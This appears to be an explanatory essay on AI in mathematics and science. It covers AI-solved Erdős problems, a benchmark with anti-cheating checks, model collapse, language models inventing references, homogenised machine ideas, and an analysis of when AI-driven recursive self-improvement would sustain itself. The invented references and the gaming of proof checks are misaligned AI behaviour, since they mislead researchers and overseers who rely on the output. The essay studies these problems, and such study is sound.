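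Both the number of points and the number of unit distances now grow exponentially with f. In an invented example with 1,000^f points and 2,000^f unit distances, the exponent is log 2,000 / log 1,000 ≈ 1.10 for every f, so it does not fall towards 1 as f grows. The hard part is finding number systems in which the unit steps outweigh the losses elsewhere. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable infinite sequences of such systems, and had used them in coding theory and in the study of how densely spheres can be packed.

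The improvement is tiny in practice. In Alon and colleagues' example, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, so n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits before n^ε reached even 2. Any fixed ε above zero still refutes the conjecture. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

### A new method or a neglected problem

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, commented on the proof in the same paper, and most praised it highly. Alon thought it fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had tried the problem. Erdős had offered $500 for an answer either way. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to that standard. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting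 in itself and not just as a sign of things to come.

The proof was also useful to other mathematicians. Quanta Magazine reports that four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about how quickly the sums and products of a set of numbers must grow. Weitzman's model describes this kind of chain, in which one new combination becomes material for the next.

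They disagreed about how much of it was new. Arul Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Bloom was surprised, but less so when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He thought people had missed it because finding it required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough class field theory, a specialised part of number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each of these four conditions, and the conditions were independent, only one in ten thousand would meet them all.

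Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the commentary would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they did on the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. She also noted that the AI's paper did not cite closely related work.

Other comments suggest that the step looks easier in hindsight than it was. Will Sawin explained that replacing Erdős's grid with another fixed number system gives essentially the same bound, so the obvious first experiment does not suggest that changing the system helps. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of number systems, but only with a limited number of coordinates. He had thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but found it "very scary" because such attempts often fail after a lot of work.

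The ingredients seem to have been known and the combination new. In Boden's terms this is a good example of combining, because the model selected a promising link between distant fields and made it work. It seems less like transforming, because the model brought in another field's rules and did not invent new ones. Shankar thought that fixing the primes and varying the number system changed the paradigm of Erdős's proof "quite a bit", but he added that the same change of perspective is familiar in parts of number theory. The solutions from January are closer to exploring, since they applied established methods within their own fields.

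Gowers proposed measuring such differences by defining a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A solver without the hints can try every possible series, but each additional yes-or-no hint doubles the number to try. The unit distance proof seemed to him to need only a few hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He guessed that a celebrated 2010s proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related problem would need many more, though he called this wild speculation.

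If he is right, AI had an advantage mainly on problems with short hint sequences that people had dismissed as unpromising. The model's written reasoning fits this, because according to Shankar most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. Gowers felt relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, since he could imagine finding a counterexample through persistence and luck, but he did not expect the relief to last.

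### Two out of sixty-eight

Nobody can judge a success rate from announcements alone. Tao complained in a lecture that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom cite his lecture. To measure a success rate, they chose 68 conjectures in advance, all open as of August 2026. Bloom picked problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. He admits that the choice is personal, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics.

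Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, only a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, and it had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepted. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra make further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more problems. These later runs did not follow the same rules, so the total of five is not a benchmark score.

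| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can n numbers be if every selection from them has a different sum? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if each finite part is almost two-colourable? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
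| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every fraction from 1 up to 2 occur as a growth exponent for graphs that avoid some pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n positive whole numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra's proof shows that the conjecture is false, because the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough.

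Three of the five results are proofs, and one of them settles the Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548), a well-known question in graph theory. Gowers's distinction between lucky counterexamples and real proofs therefore became much less reassuring within months. But Erdős had been wrong about problems 1 and 74, as he was about unit distances. These two cases support Litt's suggestion that some famous problems remain unsolved because everyone shares a mistaken belief about the answer.

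It is too early to say how creative the five solutions are. Bloom calls his summaries placeholders until experts have digested the proofs. The disproof of problem 74 uses an elementary step-by-step argument, which suggests exploring, while the disproof of problem 1 builds its sets of numbers from specially designed matrices. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked.

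At a 3 percent success rate and $300 per attempt, one solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for an important result. Further solutions cost more. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. Some of that money was spent solving the same problems again, so these totals don't give a reliable rate of diminishing returns. The other 63 conjectures are still open, though Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of them.

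### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with no human authors. Liu reports that they form 372 families of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems, or roughly one family for every eleven problems. The claims go far beyond Erdős's list and include a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. Liu thinks many of the papers would be publishable in top journals if they are correct.

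About half of the results were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, explain that all three withdrawn manuscripts contained the same sign error, which invalidated a construction they depended on. Liu also reports that a checking program he helped develop found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Eleven papers are weak evidence of the error rate across the whole collection, and a mistake in a proof may be easy to repair. An independent check by people without a competing tool would be more convincing.

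Formal checking of the collection is uneven. Jiang and colleagues inspected the documentation for four families by 20 October but did not recheck the proofs. For the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's Lean files cover the main bound but not the applications later in the paper. For another family, on the volumes of convex shapes, they cover only some of the geometric inequalities. The catalogue has no link to a Lean proof for the special case of the Hodge conjecture.

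OpenAI says most of the results took ChatGPT Pro an average of three hours of computing. If even half of them hold up, a company will have produced a large body of research mathematics in very little time. But specialists in many different fields will have to judge whether the results contain new methods, and they can't read papers as fast as a model writes them. Some of them will also have to look for precedents. Researchers had already suggested that key ideas in an earlier set of ten OpenAI results, from August, came from their own unpublished work, a complaint much like Mestre's about the enzyme system.

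### What a proof checker can settle

AI has done so well here in large part because proofs are easy to check. If a system produces a hundred wrong proofs and one right one, Lean checks every step and rejects the wrong ones. A literature-based search for new treatments has no such filter. To guard against cheating, Adamczewski and Bloom's software also compares the submitted theorem with the original, allows no extra assumptions and checks everything again in an environment isolated from the one where the model works.

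Jiang and colleagues stress that Lean checks only the formal statement, which may differ from the question people had in mind. In September OpenAI released a proof of about 230,000 lines concerning a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement captured the informal one. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or matters to anyone, so a copy of Alon's coding proof would have passed as easily as the original.

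Even within mathematics, AI has spread unevenly. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used an AI model to read the disclosures of AI use in all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted on the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share that reported substantive use, such as help with constructing a proof, rose from 1.4 percent in March to 14.1 percent in August. Over the whole period it was 11.7 percent in combinatorics, the field to which many Erdős problems belong, but only 2.2 percent in the study of partial differential equations and 1.9 percent in numerical analysis. Some of this gap may come from different disclosure habits, but it is still a reason not to assume that success on Erdős's problems will carry over to the rest of mathematics, let alone to other sciences.

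The difference in checking effort is much larger outside mathematics. At Astra's success rate of 3 percent, a researcher needs about 33 attempts for each success. If each attempt were a treatment that needed a trial as long as the 17-week test of fish oil, 33 trials in a row would take almost eleven years. Running them side by side would save time, but all 33 would still need patients and funding.

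## Machine-written text and the quality of information

Outside mathematics, people still have to judge most new results themselves, and machines now add text to the archives faster than anyone can read it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the public web contains such text in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026, scored them with AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

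Machine text is most common on sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses, where 27.5 percent of pages contain it. On the most central sites, which include the Internet Archive and the European Union's pages, the figure is 11.6 percent. These figures are weak evidence of information quality because they don't measure whether the text is true, or distinguish pages that a person wrote and a model polished from pages that a machine wrote entirely.

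### Training on machine output

Developers train language models largely on web text, some of which older models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the danger of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on ordinary text, trained the next one on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, the model responded to a prompt about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later models lose more and more of the original variety.

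A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows the mechanism. Draw n numbers from it and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw n numbers from the new curve and fit again. The fitted variance measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so on average it comes out too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds the expected variance is

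E(v_t) = v0·(1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 numbers per round, the average variance falls by 1 percent each round, to half its starting value after 69 rounds and about 37 percent after 100. A typical run ends lower, at about 13 percent, because a few runs with large variances pull up the average.

A statistician could correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance. The expected variance would then stay constant, but in a typical run the variance would still fall to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies the new randomness added in each round as the main cause of collapse. Larger samples slow the process, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves an upper limit on the time to collapse that grows in proportion to the sample size.

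| Data used in each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the latest model | 37% |
| 1,000 numbers from the latest model | 90% |
| 100 numbers at first, doubling every round | 98% |
| 100 numbers from the latest model and the 100 original ones | 99% |

Doubling the sample each round is impractical, since round 30 alone would need more than 50 billion numbers. Keeping the originals works better and takes almost no extra resources.

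### Keeping the originals and checking the copies

The last row of the table gives the standard reply to Shumailov's result. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that when developers add machine output to the original data instead of replacing that data, the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. Developers can do this because archives of the web from before 2022 still exist. But those archives contain nothing about later events, so developers also need new, reliable text.

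According to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), developers turn to machine-made data because the demand for training data far exceeds the supply of high-quality human writing. The paper proposes a filter to prevent the damage such data can cause. Filtering can also improve training. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which machine-made examples that had passed a check were much better training material than unchecked ones, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples.

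This is possible because the checker adds information that the generator lacked. If a model writes 1,000 solutions to programming problems and only 50 pass the tests, a developer can train the next model on those 50. But the result depends on the checker. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0, a model estimates it at 1, and a faulty checker puts it at 0.2. If each round of filtering moves the model's estimate halfway towards the checker's value, the estimates improve greatly, to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, but never fall below 0.2. A model that started at 0.1 would get worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses such checkers for linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships. Whether filtering helps depends on the checker's bias, its strictness and the amount of machine-made data.

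Collapse in its original form therefore happens only if developers throw away the human data and check nothing, and they have good reasons to keep that data and to run checks. Machine text was already common on the web when OpenAI released the models that solved Erdős problems in 2026. The worry is more serious for writing that has no reliable checker, including much of the scientific literature.

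### More papers, and prose that no longer helps

Two large studies have measured how AI affects scientific output. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To estimate whether later authors had used a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choice with that of the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that looked machine-assisted, and compared adopters with similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

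After researchers adopted language models, their output rose by 36 percent on the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing, 53 percent on the biology server bioRxiv, and 60 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. The increase was largest for those who probably had to write in a second language, reaching 89 percent in biology among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests much of the gain came from faster writing.

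The figures do not prove that AI caused the increase. The method can detect adoption only when someone posts a paper, so the recorded adoption date tends to fall in a productive period. Authors may also start using AI because they have several papers to finish. However, the effect today could be larger, because the data end before models could search the literature and run analyses.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether polished prose still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed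 the same reversal. Editors who used to sort papers partly by how well they read have lost a quick way to judge them, though it was always unreliable.

### Whether science has narrowed

Hao, Xu and colleagues covered a much longer period in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). They used a language model to search 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 for those that apply AI, and found 310,957 (0.75 percent), most of which used older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

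To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took equal batches of AI and non-AI papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 percent shorter for the AI batches. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working separately on the same popular problem. AI research was concentrated in areas with plentiful data.

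The distance measure depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, but a second measure, based on how evenly the papers spread over topics, gave the same result. A larger problem is that the study concludes that AI shrinks the range of science as a whole, but shows only that AI papers cover less ground than other papers. The total range would shrink only if researchers left other topics to write AI papers, rather than writing them in addition to everything else. That is plausible given the rewards, but harder to show.

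Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, found that adopters were 12 percent more likely to cite books and that the works they cited were slightly newer and less famous. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can read more widely and still choose a problem with plenty of data. They also mostly concern different technologies. The wider reading is a good sign for retrieval, provided that the works cited exist.

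### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for invented ones. They searched several databases for each title and counted the titles they could not find. Some references had failed this test even before language models, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers treated only the excess over that earlier rate as invented.

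The excess was small until 2023 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 it was 0.27 percent of references in peer-reviewed biomedical papers, or about one in 370, and 1.91 percent on SSRN. The estimate for all of 2025 was 146,932 invented references across the four collections studied. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among real ones, so the problem is hard to solve by rejecting a small number of bad papers.

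Existing checks caught few of the invented references. Moderators at the physics and mathematics server rejected a disproportionate number of manuscripts containing them, but 78.8 percent of the invented references still got through. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Some then get their own entries in Google Scholar because other papers have cited them, so a reader who looks one up may find an entry that seems to confirm it is real. Future models may also learn them from the published papers.

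In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported a second audit that found a much lower rate. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, one in 2,828 biomedical papers had at least one invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Tay, a librarian who compared the two audits, puts Topaz's rate for late 2025 at 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao's rate is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times Topaz's rate.

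Much of the difference probably comes from what each team checked. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz and colleagues kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23 percent of them. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references must have included many fabrications. According to the extract from the letter in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, 91 percent of the references they flagged in a test were fabricated, but the test could not measure how many they missed. Zhao's method could overestimate fabrication if authors now cite more genuine works that databases do not cover. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both audits found a steep rise.

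### How alike machine ideas are

More text can add less information if it contains errors or repeats itself. Several studies suggest that machine ideas resemble one another more than human ideas do. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared 400 ideas for new products from people and from GPT-4. On a map of the ideas divided into 35 squares, the human ideas occupied 20 squares and GPT-4's ideas occupied 16. But people and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored high on both novelty and customers' willingness to buy.

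People who use AI also seem to produce less varied ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pooled earlier experiments, found that the diversity of ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations when people had AI help. That is a large effect, but the estimate comes from only six measurements. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found signs that giving the AI a range of characters reduces the problem, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

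The similarity persists in newer models. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared answers from different companies' models. When the task was to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between answers, where 0 means no measured difference, fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a broader set of 100 real requests, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt only once, and a common style or format could account for part of the change.

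Such measurements can easily mislead, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They re-examined a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which argued that language models were converging on the same few answers. That paper counted two answers as convergent if their similarity was above 0.8, and its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs were also above 0.8. Real convergence still seemed to exist, since the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

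In their own test, they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Rarer metaphors also appeared, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so users can avoid some of the repetition.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine models. The researchers identified four to eight earlier works behind each paper, gave the models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked each model for a new idea. Only 12.1 percent of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64 percent of the machine ideas. People more often set out to explain something, measure it, or address a possible failure of a method.

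In Weitzman's model, all new ideas come from combining old ones. The machines behaved much more like this model than the scientists did. But the machines were prompted to look for gaps across the papers they had received, which encourages combining ideas. The scientists had also been free to start from a failed experiment or a strange measurement that no abstract mentioned.

Similarity matters because a repeated idea adds nothing new. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model produce 4,000 ideas on each of several topics and found only about 200 different ones per topic. On that evidence, counting every idea would overstate the number of different ideas about twentyfold.

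### What happened when people tried the ideas

Expert reviewers in that study judged the machine's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas worked in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from an AI system and 19 from people. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

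| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. They came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and a newer model might do better. The experts' first scores were a poor guide to how the projects turned out, for both human and AI ideas, and this may be a more lasting lesson.

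### When checking sets the pace

Suppose a field writes 1,000 papers a year, its reviewers check them all, and half are sound. Output then rises tenfold, but reviewers can check only twice as many papers as before. The share they check falls to a fifth. What happens to the number of confirmed results depends on the quality of the new papers:

| | Before | Ten times the output, same quality | Ten times the output, lower quality |
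|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers checked | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that are sound | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Sound papers confirmed | 500 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Sound papers left unchecked | 0 | 4,000 | 1,600 |

In the last column, the field produces four times as many sound papers as before but can identify fewer of them. Once there are more papers than reviewers can handle, writing more does not increase the number confirmed. That number depends on how much reviewers can check and how well they choose what to read, much as testing capacity limits growth in Weitzman's model. Tim Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, repeats another writer's comparison of writing more papers to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

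The load on reviewers is already growing quickly in some fields. ICLR had 7,243 submissions and about 28,000 reviews in 2024. *Nature* reported about 19,500 submissions and 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference. This growth also reflects the popularity of AI research. If each review took 52.5 minutes, the average for the short papers in Si's second study, the 2026 reviews would take about 66,000 hours. The detection company Pangram Labs judged that 21 percent of the 2026 reviews were entirely machine-written. It sells the detector it used, so an independent check would be welcome, but many reviewers have clearly started using machines to write their reviews.

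Machine review need not be bad. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could look for inconsistent methods and verify claims. Mathijs de Vaan, a co-author, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step is to find out whether language models can identify the more rigorous papers. If they can, the capacity to check papers would grow with computing power, as the capacity to write them does, and there would be enough critics for the kind of selection Drexler hoped for.

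Machine checking works best where there is something definite to check against. Lean checks formal proofs, and test suites check software, though less completely. References should be next, because a program can look up every title in a database. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references before publication and also screen older papers.

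A program can guess fairly well whether a reference is invented without searching a database. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and trained a classifier on the wording of the references alone. Given one real and one invented reference, it rates the invented one as more suspicious about 88 percent of the time. This is useful for a first pass but not for a final decision. Suppose such a classifier catches 80 percent of invented references and wrongly flags 20 percent of real ones. Among 10,000 references, 27 of them invented, it would flag about 22 of the invented ones and nearly 2,000 real ones. Each flagged reference would still have to be checked in a database, but these would be only a fifth of the total.

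Zhao and colleagues consider this one of the easiest checks. It is much harder to tell whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it, and they think the gap between what models can write and what programs can verify is probably widening. For an untested research idea, there may be nothing to look up. The reviewers in Si's study could judge a finished project in under an hour only because someone had spent about a hundred hours carrying it out.

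## AI used to build AI: how strong the feedback is

AI developers can test many ideas by running a program, often in far less time than the researchers in Si's study needed. They also increasingly use their own models to write and run these programs, so a better model can help to build the next one. AI laboratories are therefore the most direct place to look for the feedback in the fifth link of the information argument. In the extreme case, which developers call recursive self-improvement, a system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached this point, but a runaway might not require full automation.

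### What the laboratories measure

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure leaves out code that isn't merged, such as temporary scripts and experiments. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

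In September Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research and engineering tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, though none had reached AL5.

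The company based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

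By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may produce more or less work than a person does in a day. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

All these figures come from companies that sell the models, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them 20 percent of their time. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason to distrust surveys.

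The laboratories still rely on surveys. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Two months later, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey, from the company's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility in its report that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

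### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Writing code is only one part of AI research. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the job would go only 5 times faster, because the other fifth would take as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

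| Share of work sped up | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

The first row uses the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic, which is 26 percent. If only that work had sped up, the company would be at most 1.35 times as fast. If that work goes ten times faster, another 64 percent goes twice as fast because Claude collaborates on it, and the last 10 percent stays the same, the company would be 2.2 times as fast. The tenfold and twofold speed-ups are invented, because the index measures who does the work, not how much time this saves.

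By the same formula, the survey answers also depend on a large assumption. An eightfold increase in coding speed would make staff four times as productive only if 86 percent of their work had sped up as much as coding did.

Moreover, p has to be the share of time that the work took before AI, but the laboratories' figures describe the work they do now. When AI makes a kind of work easier, people do more of it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have been done, so although the company benefited from the fixes, they did not save it four years of research time.

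Programmers elsewhere are producing far more code too. Anthropic reports that users of GitHub, the main website for sharing software, made about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025 and were on pace for 14 billion in 2026. The amount of useful software they finish probably won't grow as much.

Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. But an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If machines take over more of the reviewing, p rises, and the table shows that this can matter more than speeding up the coding further.

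### How strong the loop would have to be

A fourfold or even tenfold speed-up becomes a runaway only if it keeps growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would continue to accelerate even if a laboratory stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in the growth equation it means a feedback exponent above 1.

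Their starting point is the idea production function, with algorithmic efficiency as the stock of ideas. A model's algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers find a way to reach the same ability with half the computing. Three numbers, multiplied together, give the strength of the loop:

1. **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1.
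2. **The response of capability** is the number of points that a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as efficiency grows. They estimate 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
3. **The effect on research** is how much one more point raises effective research effort. This is the least certain of the three.

The loop sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × (effect on research) is greater than 1, so each point has to add more than about 15 percent to research effort.

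A year's progress triples efficiency, which adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points. If those points let the same staff and computers do three times as much research, the laboratory could stop expanding and still triple its efficiency the following year. If the increase in research were more than threefold, progress would speed up.

To estimate the third number, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Studies from that time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain in the later survey is real, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. That is well below the threshold, so they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

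The table repeats the calculation for other possible gains. The two lowest, 1.4 and 2, are the ends of the range in a 2026 METR survey of technical workers.

| Research gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
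| 11.7 times | 16.6% | 1 | no limit |

The last row is the threshold. It comes to 16.6 percent instead of 15 because the gains compound within each point.

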